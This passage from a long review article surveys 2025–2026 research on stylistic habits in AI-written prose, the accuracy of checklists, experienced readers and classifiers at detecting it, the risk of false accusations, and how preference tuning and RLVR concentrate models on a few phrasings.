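| Original papers | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The habit isn't common to all chatbots. GPT-4o didn't have it, and neither did Tülu 3 8B at any of three stages of post-training. A search for one phrase can miss a shift to another construction. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers after a critical review, its use of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Related phrases don't always become more common together. In real papers, "rather than" rose from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026, while "instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105.

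*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines the wider family of "not X but Y" constructions in short texts of different genres by three Claude models. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect. The rates here are per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Models | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
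| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The models seem to overuse the construction in speeches and underuse it in informal answers. However, with seven comparisons, a result needs a p-value of about 0.007 to meet the usual standard, and neither comes close. The sample of informal answers was 21 passages of a few hundred words each. If they averaged 300 words, the rate of 1.3 would correspond to a single use. The human speeches dated from the time of Jefferson and Lincoln, so that comparison mixes differences between people and models with differences between centuries.

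Errors in the counting software matter even more. In a test on Italian texts, 82% of the matches that Boggia's software found in model writing were genuine, but only 17% of those in human writing were. Most of the false matches were ordinary uses of "but". A rough correction is

corrected rate = counted rate × share of matches that are genuine

If the Italian shares also held for English, the rates for oratory would be 2.5 for people and 27.5 for models, a ratio of 11. The rates for informal answers would be 1.4 and 1.1, so the models' underuse would nearly disappear. The English software may be more accurate, and the formula ignores genuine uses that the software missed. But Zamaraeva and colleagues found a similar problem with "X, not Y". In their data, 38% of matches were genuine in 2019 papers and 94% in 2026 papers. Correcting for this changes a fourfold rise into a tenfold one. Anyone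 who counts constructions with software should check a sample of matches by hand, separately for the human and the model texts.

Frequency also doesn't show whether a particular use is bad. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of Mandarin, points out that denying one thing and asserting another is the normal way to correct a misconception. It counts a use as a tic only when it doesn't suit its context, whereas methods such as Antislop suppress phrases because they are too common.

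Two members of Zamaraeva's team tested this on "rather than" by labelling 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying, compared with 1.6% in 2019 papers, and the other found 8.3% and none. Overall, one labelled 91 uses annoying and the other 66, but they agreed on only 19, so most uses of the phrase are acceptable and readers often disagree about which are not. Because 2026 papers use it about eight times on average, the team estimates that roughly half of them contain at least one use that would annoy a given annotator.

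### Constructions that are hard to process

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. They include:

- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail")
- nouns used as verbs ("calendar it")
- three or more nouns in a row ("horror movie soundtrack generator")
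- relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate")
- pairs of words that never occur together in a large reference collection
- long distances between words that depend on each other

The team collected casual chats, coding sessions and school essays from nine recent commercial and open models, plus some smaller ones. They then translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. Translation keeps roughly the same meaning, so if a feature becomes less common, the model could have said the same thing without it. The translated text had fewer rare word pairs across almost all nine models and all three settings, and it usually had fewer inanimate subjects and nouns used as verbs. The differences were smaller in the essays than in chat and coding.

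Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so a human author's text would probably also lose some of these features. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because text from the Llama models and the base Olmo model changed much less under the same treatment. In the Olmo family, the effect on rare word pairs grew from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model.

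The direct comparison with people is weaker. For inanimate subjects and rare word pairs, it relies on essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, who may avoid unusual phrasing because they are still learning to write. For sentence structure in chat, the human text comes from film and television subtitles. The study also did not test readers, so it shows that models use constructions that earlier experiments found difficult, but not whether people struggle with these texts.

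Clark and colleagues suspect that RLVR encourages compressed language because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person can easily follow them. To test part of this idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for each token. "Knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong" both counted as correct. Without a constraint keeping it close to its starting point, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time. The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions. A length penalty can therefore cause one of these habits, though the experiment doesn't show that commercial developers trained their models this way.

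### How the list changes between versions

A list of tics can go out of date with the next release. Druck tracked 11 well-known ones, including "landscape" and "delve", and found that their average strength fell by 21% to 50% across the three model families. GPT-6 Astra used well-known tics 29% less often than human writers, but it used phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often. Other tics are short-lived, such as the "goblins" that appeared too often in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

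The families also differ in their tics. Claude Opus 5 overuses superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro overuses formal transitions such as "furthermore". Druck reports that 65% of tics are specific to one family.

Graphite reports nearly 13,000 tics across nine models, and the study's summary for search engines gives more than 7,000 for the three newest. Both totals depend on the size of the sample and on the threshold for counting a phrase as a tic, which Franzen gives as twice the human rate. One habit can also be counted several times, if a two-word phrase and the three-word phrases that contain it all meet the threshold.

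Turnover between versions was smaller than the 45% overlap between Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's tics suggests. That percentage is the share of all the tics found in either model that were common to both. Astra had about 3,700 tics, slightly more than Sol. If Sol had 3,600, the two lists together would contain about 5,000 different tics, with about 2,300 on both, so roughly six in ten of Astra's tics would also have been Sol's. Some tics found in only one model may have barely changed in frequency, since a phrase that fell from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate would drop off the list. Other changes were large, such as the increase in "need not", which Astra used 17 times as often as Sol.

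Measures of the whole vocabulary avoid this threshold. Graphite's score measures how far a model's word frequencies are from human ones. It fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, though Franzen reports that the newer model still had 2,548 tics. Clark and colleagues found a similar improvement, with Opus 5.5 lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in eight of these. On Graphite's score, OpenAI's models moved slightly further from human writing from Sol to Astra.

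## How to recognise AI prose by its style, and when that fails

Researchers count tics to compare thousands of texts at once, but a teacher or editor usually has to judge a single text. That text may contain few of a model's tics, or a person who shares them may have written it. Some people check the text against a list of signs, some rely on an experienced reader, and some run a classifier, a program trained on texts labelled as human or AI.

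Judging each of these methods requires both its false positive rate, the share of human texts it labels as AI, and its catch rate, the share of AI texts it labels correctly. Neither number means much alone. For example, a method that labels everything as AI has a perfect catch rate but also mislabels every human text.

### Checklists

The best-known checklist is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page that volunteer editors maintain to help find undisclosed AI text in the encyclopedia. As of October 2026, the most common signs in new AI text included leftover formatting symbols, disclaimers about which sources were available, and vague claims of a link, such as "associated with". The page also lists signs that don't work, including perfect grammar and bland or formal prose.

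Stylistic tics change from model to model, so the checklist has to change too. Overuse of em dashes is now listed as a historical sign, dated 2022 to September 2026. Anyone who still relies on it will miss most text from the newest models and suspect people who like dashes, though it can help identify text from older models.

Someone using a checklist must also decide which signs matter and how many are enough. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues studied 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text, and surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont. Students often cited a neutral tone and a lack of emotion as signs of AI, while editors cited enthusiasm and promotional language. Some students looked for grammatical errors and others for their absence. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that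 people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. For example, enthusiasm looks wrong in an encyclopedia article, as does careful neutrality in a message between friends.

About half of the editors' tags came with a reason. The share of reasons that cited a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026, as editors increasingly linked instead to a noticeboard where they coordinate the clean-up. The noticeboard may contain good evidence, but a writer who sees only the link doesn't know which objection to answer. The study did not check whether the tags were correct, so it gives no error rate for the checklist.

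### Experienced readers

Most people do little better than chance at recognising AI prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and another in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* that people who often write with language models can do much better. The researchers began with five freelancers. Four rarely or never used language models for writing, and they labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI but also 52% of the human ones. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds.

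Five experienced readers judged whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half, each from a real article's title, subtitle and length. The readers had no training or feedback, but their majority vote misjudged only one article, which was written by AI.

A single experienced reader is less reliable than a majority vote of five. Individually, the five readers caught 59% to 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 1% to 12% of the human ones. Voting removes many of these errors if the readers make different mistakes. If each of five readers independently catches 90% of AI texts, at least three of them will catch a given text 99% of the time. The vote produced no false positives among 150 human articles, but a method that wrongly flags 2% of human articles on average would have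 about a 5% chance of the same result.

The readers explained every decision, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They noticed that the experts in an AI article tended to sound alike, and that human journalists keep using "says" where a model tends to use "notes" or "explains". One reader noticed which names the AI articles used. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

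The less experienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words models overused. This knowledge could mislead them. When they mistook human writing for AI, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

Paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles hardly affected the readers' accuracy, but one of the five readers did much worse with a newer model, o1-pro. This reader had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each earlier round, but caught 17% of o1-pro's, and none after the team told o1-pro to avoid the clues that the readers had described. The reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of human writing. The other four still caught between 87% and 100% of the disguised articles.

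All of these articles came from models released by the end of 2024. Druck found that well-known tics have since weakened, which suggests that readers need to keep learning new clues, so the 2025 results may not apply to someone judging text from a 2026 model.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier gives each text a score and labels it as AI if the score passes a threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how classifiers perform when new models arrive. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They then trained classifiers on different sets of rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

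Classifiers trained on a model's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught over 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, a new kind of model from Meta, at 3.8%. These two models also differed most from their nearest predecessors in word frequency. Training only on new models doesn't solve the problem either, since classifiers trained on OpenAI's latest versions caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

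Twenty-three classifiers run side by side, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewrites. They also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each added classifier makes some new mistakes. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged even fewer human abstracts (one of 5,000) but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

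The newest general-purpose models can recognise AI prose without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon and a later version of Pangram each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human documents and Pangram flagged none. One member of the team works for Pangram's developer.

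These results are compatible with Nakajima and Mizuno's. An article that a model wrote from scratch is easier to detect than a human abstract that a model has rewritten, since the rewrite keeps the person's content and often some of the wording. In the smaller sample, Fable 5.2 detected 96.5% of the texts written entirely by AI but only 81% of those in which AI had written or edited prose based on a person's ideas. A new model's vocabulary can also be different enough to defeat a detector that was accurate the month before, so detectors need retesting after each major release.

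Most of the models' verdicts did not depend on dates in the text, which are a clue unrelated to style. When the team changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, each of the three leading models it tested changed at most four verdicts on who had written the prose. Opus 5.5 did sometimes argue that a text must be human because it contained a date before ChatGPT's release. When it argued this about human texts that AI had edited, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

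### Telling models apart

A classifier can also identify which model wrote a text. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models and trained a classifier on most of them. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They then altered the answers to see which clues the classifier relied on.

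| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words hidden | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A classifier can tell which model wrote most answers from word choice alone, since shuffling the words destroys the grammar but lowers its accuracy by only a few points. Accuracy also stays above 90% after paraphrasing or translation, which replace much of the wording, so the classifier must also be using what each model includes in its answers. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT tended to give long explanations with background, while Claude's were shorter and more direct.

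Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of altered text. Their results show that clues remain after paraphrasing, but a classifier trained only on the original texts might miss them.

Newer models from the largest companies remain easy to tell apart. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5, with no examples to learn from, named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other companies, no model they tested was right more than 35% of the time. These companies' models may be harder to identify because some of them learned from the leading models' output. Kimi K3's texts were usually mistaken for Claude's, and Alibaba's for GPT's. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 60%. But Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026)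 report in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that some trace of the individual model can survive such training.

Models can write similar stories even when a classifier can tell the models apart. Small differences are enough for the classifier if they recur in every text, and a reader comparing two plots would probably overlook them.

### Recognising AI text and disliking it

Disliking a text is a different judgement from recognising it as AI-written. Shaib and colleagues studied the dislike by asking 19 people in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what made a text "slop", then reduced the answers to seven criteria. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, decided whether each was slop, and marked the passages that failed a criterion.

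The table shows how much the copy-editors agreed on whether a text had each problem. The measure, Gwet's AC1, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Criterion | Problem | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.75 |
| Bias | Slanted or subjective wording | 0.73 |
| Density | Too little content for the length | 0.55 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation | 0.51 |
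| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the task | 0.24 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or overcomplicated language | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and templates | 0.15 |

The copy-editors agreed on whether an article was slop overall about as often as they would have by chance. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 for the three pairs of copy-editors. On average they called about 36% of the articles slop, and two people who did that at random would agree about 54% of the time. Yet 64% to 80% of the passages that one copy-editor marked overlapped with another's, so they often noticed the same faults but disagreed about whether those faults made the article slop.

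All seven criteria predicted whether a copy-editor would call a text slop, with relevance, density and tone the strongest predictors. Relevance and tone were also among the criteria on which the copy-editors agreed least, which helps explain why their verdicts differed. The problems that predicted the verdict also varied by type of text. They were style, bias and usefulness in news articles, and factual errors and poor structure in short answers. The copy-editors gave their verdict before marking any passages, so some may have searched harder for faults in texts they had already called slop.

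GPT-5 and two other models were poor substitutes for the copy-editors. The models called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, compared with about 35% for the copy-editors, and their agreement with the copy-editors was close to chance. But the copy-editors barely agreed with one another, so there was no settled verdict for the models to match.

In conversation, people mix guesses about whether AI wrote a message with criticism of the person who sent it. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students an exchange in which one person replies to another's view on dating with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a rebuke rather than a guess about who had written the message.

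### What a 2% false positive rate means

When such a remark becomes a formal accusation, the accuser needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how many of the texts are AI-written, as well as on the test:

share of flags that are right = AI texts flagged / (AI texts flagged + human texts flagged)

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 50. The test has a false positive rate of 2% and catches 90% of AI essays, so it flags 45 of the 50 AI essays and 19 of the 950 human ones. About 30% of the 64 accusations are therefore wrong, even though the test correctly clears 98% of human essays. If AI had written only five of the 1,000 essays, about 82% of the accusations would be wrong.

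The next table keeps the original 50 AI essays and applies some error rates from this section. Researchers measured those rates on articles and abstracts, so the results for essays are only illustrative.

| Method | Human essays flagged | AI essays flagged | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 19 | 45 | 30% |
| The same test, catching 26.6% of a new model's essays | 19 | 13 | 59% |
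| 23 classifiers side by side | 113 | 49 | 70% |
| One experienced reader, on average | 53 | 43 | 55% |
| One inexperienced reader, on average | 491 | 28 | 95% |

If a test catches fewer AI essays after a new model appears but flags as many innocent students as before, its accusations become less reliable even though its false positive rate hasn't changed. An inexperienced reader's accusations would be no more reliable than picking students at random. With Pangram's rate of one false positive in 5,000, the expected number of innocent students flagged would be about 0.2.

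Repeated testing adds to the risk. With a 2% false-positive rate per essay, a student who submits ten essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. If the student's natural style triggers the test, the flags will cluster on that student's essays, and checking a second essay or using a similar second test will provide little protection.

### Writers wrongly accused

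In May 2026, a writer whose story was in contention for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine for doing so. The accusation of misconduct failed, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta's method was only a few months early, given how well the newest models perform. Even so, a model's verdict is a probability, and an accused author can do little to contest it without knowing the model's error rate on similar writing.

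Many people worry that such accusations fall most often on those who learned formal English at school, including English speakers in countries where companies have hired raters. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, suggests that detectors might flag Nigerian writers more often because post-training had moved an older Llama model closer to Nigerian English. Chooi did not test any detectors, but cites research from 2023 that found them biased against non-native speakers. Morgenstern and colleagues cite another early study, in which 14 detectors correctly classified 96% of texts that people wrote in English but only 76% of texts that people wrote in another language and a machine translated.

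Much of this evidence concerns old detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises the same worry about autistic writers, but its experiment used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Nakajima and Mizuno found that this detector missed more than two thirds of the rewrites by each modern model and was only modestly better than chance at telling them from human abstracts. Its mistakes are therefore a poor guide to those of current detectors, but they would still matter to anyone whose school uses a tool of similar quality.

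Results from current commercial detectors are more reassuring. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT. Pangram's single error in 5,000 scientific abstracts also suggests that formal English alone does not trigger it. But both detectors can also label a text "mixed". When the admissions study counted that label as AI, Pangram's false positive rate rose a lot and GPTZero's rose slightly. GPTZero's rate increased about tenfold only when the study also accepted its less confident verdicts.

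A low average false positive rate can also hide a higher rate for a small group. If the rate were 2% for 500 of 10,000 writers and zero for the rest, the overall rate would be only 0.1%. Desai and colleagues left out all non-English texts and some English ones that they suspected of being machine translations, so their figures don't show whether some groups face a higher rate. A direct test would compare false positive rates for different groups of writers on the same assignment.

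Human texts used to test a detector for false positives should predate chatbots or come from supervised writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) counts false positives only on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But older texts may understate how often detectors wrongly flag people writing now, some of whom have picked up phrases from chatbots. In Desai and colleagues' study, Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, compared with 0.01% of the older human documents. Some of the recent articles may be AI text that Pangram missed, so Carbon's false positive rate on recent writing is uncertain.

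Whether an accusation is false can also depend on how AI prose is defined. One dataset used by Desai and colleagues labels a text as AI prose after an edit that changes about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after more editing. A student who wrote an essay and had a chatbot correct the grammar could be guilty under the first definition but not the second.

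## How to trace a habit of style to its source in training

Comparing checkpoints can show when in training a habit appears, but not what caused it. Preference tuning may reward the habit directly, or it may exaggerate something the model already did. The mathematics of preference tuning shows how both can happen. Word counts, experiments with raters and a developer's own training records can help explain a particular habit.

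### The target of preference tuning

RLHF and DPO, as noted earlier, aim at the same ideal solution. Written in full, the target probability of a text y for a given prompt is

P(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

- P_ref(y) is the probability of the text under the reference model, the one that preference tuning starts from. This is usually an SFT model.
- R(y) is the reward, which in RLHF is the reward model's score.
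- β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.
- Z is the sum of P_ref × exp(R/β) over all possible texts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

This follows from rearranging the objective (average reward minus the distance penalty) into a fixed number minus β times the distance between the tuned model and P. A distance can't be negative, so the objective is highest when the tuned model matches P exactly.

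Z is the same for every text, so it disappears when two texts are compared:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ln(P_ref(A)/P_ref(B)) + (R(A) − R(B))/β

A text can therefore become common because the reference model already favoured it or because it earns a higher reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, simulated a case where the text the reference model favoured earned the lower reward. That text had a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, while the other had a probability of about 0.26% and a reward of 1. According to the formula, the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.13. In the simulation, the first text was still more likely at a β of 0.15, and the second was more likely at 0.10.

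### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a way to restore variety through prompting, argue that the reward itself favours familiar text. They cite research in psychology which found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. They call this typicality bias and model it as

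R(y) = U(y) + α × ln P_ref(y)

where U is how useful the text really is and α is how much raters value familiarity. Adding α × ln P_ref(y) to the reward multiplies the target probability by P_ref(y)^(α/β), so the formula becomes

P(y) is proportional to P_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(U(y)/β)

Suppose a model can begin a story in three equally good ways, and α is four times β. Each starting probability is then raised to the power 5 and rescaled.

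| Opening | Before tuning | Raised to the power 5 | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.03125 | 92% |
| B | 30% | 0.00243 | 7% |
| C | 20% | 0.00032 | 1% |

Raters prefer opening A because it was already the most common and is therefore more familiar, even though none of them thinks it is better written. Training on these preferences changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the temperature to 0.2, except that the change is permanent and applies to whole texts instead of single tokens.

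The best evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. An answer that was more probable by one standard deviation would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

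Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict. Length could also contribute, because longer texts tend to look more probable per token, so raters who liked longer answers would produce some of the same pattern. Controlling for length and clarity would show how much of the effect remains.

A second test used five base models and four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. But GPT-4 had labelled one dataset and AI had partly labelled another, so those two provide little evidence about people's preferences. On a dataset of summaries that people had rated, the models favoured the preferred summary in only 52% to 56% of pairs, and the lowest figure was within sampling error of chance. The test also didn't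 match the answers for correctness.

*Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) provides a more direct demonstration, though with designs instead of prose. In the study, 50 people chose their favourite from sets of eight designs, two of which were close to the average of the set. They picked one of those two in 56% of trials when the designs varied widely and in 34% when they varied little, compared with 25% expected by chance. If raters of prose share a similar bias, collecting more ratings won't remove it, as Skobelev and colleagues point out.

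The size of the effect on a language model is much less certain than its direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 100-token answer, α therefore has to be divided by 100, which gives about 0.006. The size of the effect then depends on β, which the developer sets. With β at 0.1, the power would be only 1.06 and the bias would have almost no effect, with the three openings appearing about 51%, 30% and 19% of the time. With β at 0.001, the power would be 6.7 and opening A would appear about 97% of the time.

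Typicality bias also can't explain everything that happens in post-training. In Olmo 3's stories, most of the variety disappeared during SFT, before any preference tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that preference tuning made stories no more predictable to an outside base model. A strong preference for familiar text should have made them more predictable.

### Why the objective favours one answer

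Even if raters don't prefer familiar text, a small β turns slight differences in reward into huge differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better of two equally familiar texts becomes e^100 (a 44-digit number) times as likely as the other. A reward model almost never gives two different texts the same score, so at this setting the target puts nearly all its probability on one text.

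Rewards that are exactly equal cause a different problem. In RLVR, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. The reward term cancels between two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference model. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely in the target, whatever the value of β. Training toward this target raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor.

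GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because it implies that the model should keep its original mix of 1s and 2s and never come to favour 2. Chance during training is a likely reason. If the model happens to produce more 1s than usual in one round, training reinforces 1s more often, which makes them more likely in the next round. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to maximising average reward, which the distance penalty only counteracts.

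To test whether a different target would preserve variety, GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards. They gave each good but unlikely answer a bonus just large enough to cancel its disadvantage:

bonus = β × ln(P_ref of the most likely good answer / P_ref of this answer)

Many runs with this bonus learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, at least in a task with only two answers.

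The results for ordinary chat requests were less clear. A small Qwen model gave an average of 4.0 distinct answers per request before training. It gave 4.0 and 3.9 after two standard methods of reinforcement learning, and 4.1 and 4.6 after two versions with the bonus. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. Standard training had hardly reduced the count, so the bonus had little to restore. Embedding diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19 with or without the bonus.

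Finished assistants can favour one option even more strongly than these theories would suggest. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options with equal probability, but they gave the same option on more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the favourite was over a million times as likely as the alternative. If a base model preferred an option by three to two, typicality bias alone would have to raise that ratio to a power of about 35 to produce such a gap. SFT and chance during training probably contribute too.

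### Words that become common after base training

These theories explain why a model might settle on a few habits, but not which words it will overuse. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) introduces two scores for finding such words and checking whether the base model already overused them.

They split each of 42,000 pre-ChatGPT medical abstracts in half. The base and fully tuned versions of six open models continued each abstract from its midpoint, and the real second half served as the human comparison. They then took a 50-word window from the same relative position in each continuation and recorded which words appeared in it, counting each word once however often it occurred.

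The Lexical Alignment Score measures overuse:

score = share of the model's windows with the word − share of human windows with the word

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) measures how much of the overuse arose after base training:

TPS = the smaller of (tuned − human) and (tuned − base), minus (base − human) if that is positive

Suppose a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the tuned model's. Its share rose by 0.08 after base training, and the base model was already 0.02 above the human share, so the TPS is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The tuned model is 0.10 above the human share, and the TPS subtracts the base model's 0.02 excess from that gap twice. The score is therefore better for ranking words than for measuring how much post-training added.

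The table gives both scores for some of the words that the tuned models overused, averaged over the six families.

| Word | Lexical Alignment Score | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| suggest | 0.093 | not in the top 20 |
| finding | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| furthermore | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| additionally | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| highlight | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| crucial | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Almost all the overuse of "furthermore" appeared after base training. "Suggest" has the highest overuse score in the table, but the base models overused it just as much (0.096). Someone who compared only the finished assistants' writing with people's would have attributed the overuse of both words to post-training.

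Both scores use differences in shares, so they favour common words. "These" and "to" rank near the top, while a rare word such as "delve" can become many times more frequent and still score low. The models also wrote at a temperature of 0, which can turn a slight preference for a word into constant use.

The Triangulated Preference Shift can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT, because it compares a base model with a model that has been through both. Suppose that, in the example above, an SFT checkpoint had already used the word in 19% of windows. SFT would then account for seven of the eight points of increase, but the TPS would still be 0.06. Replacing the base model with the SFT checkpoint gives a score of 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, which shows that preference tuning was not the main cause. This calculation is possible for model families with public SFT checkpoints, such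 as OLMo.

The open model must also share the habit being traced. *Not X, but When* counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" in answers from 12 open checkpoints and several commercial models. People used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and the commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. Ten of the open checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times, so following them through SFT and DPO would reveal little about why commercial models overuse it.

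Comparing finished commercial models is a poor way to find which stage of training produced a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that em dash use differed between companies, and that GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 per 1,000 words when told to avoid them. The paper attributes such differences to post-training as a whole, including SFT data and default instructions, rather than to RLHF alone. But companies also choose different data for base training, and the comparison can't rule that out as a cause.

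### What raters prefer

If raters are responsible for a model's overuse of certain words, they should prefer texts that contain those words. Juzek and Ward (2024) tested this in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* with 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had recently become much more common in medical abstracts. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each abstract, one with at least three of the words and one with none. The raters were 201 people in India, chosen because companies often hire raters in lower-income countries.

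The raters showed no clear preference overall (p = 0.17), but when an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", they tended to choose the other version. Juzek and Ward suspect that some raters already associated the word with AI. Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may also have made the abstracts containing them worse.

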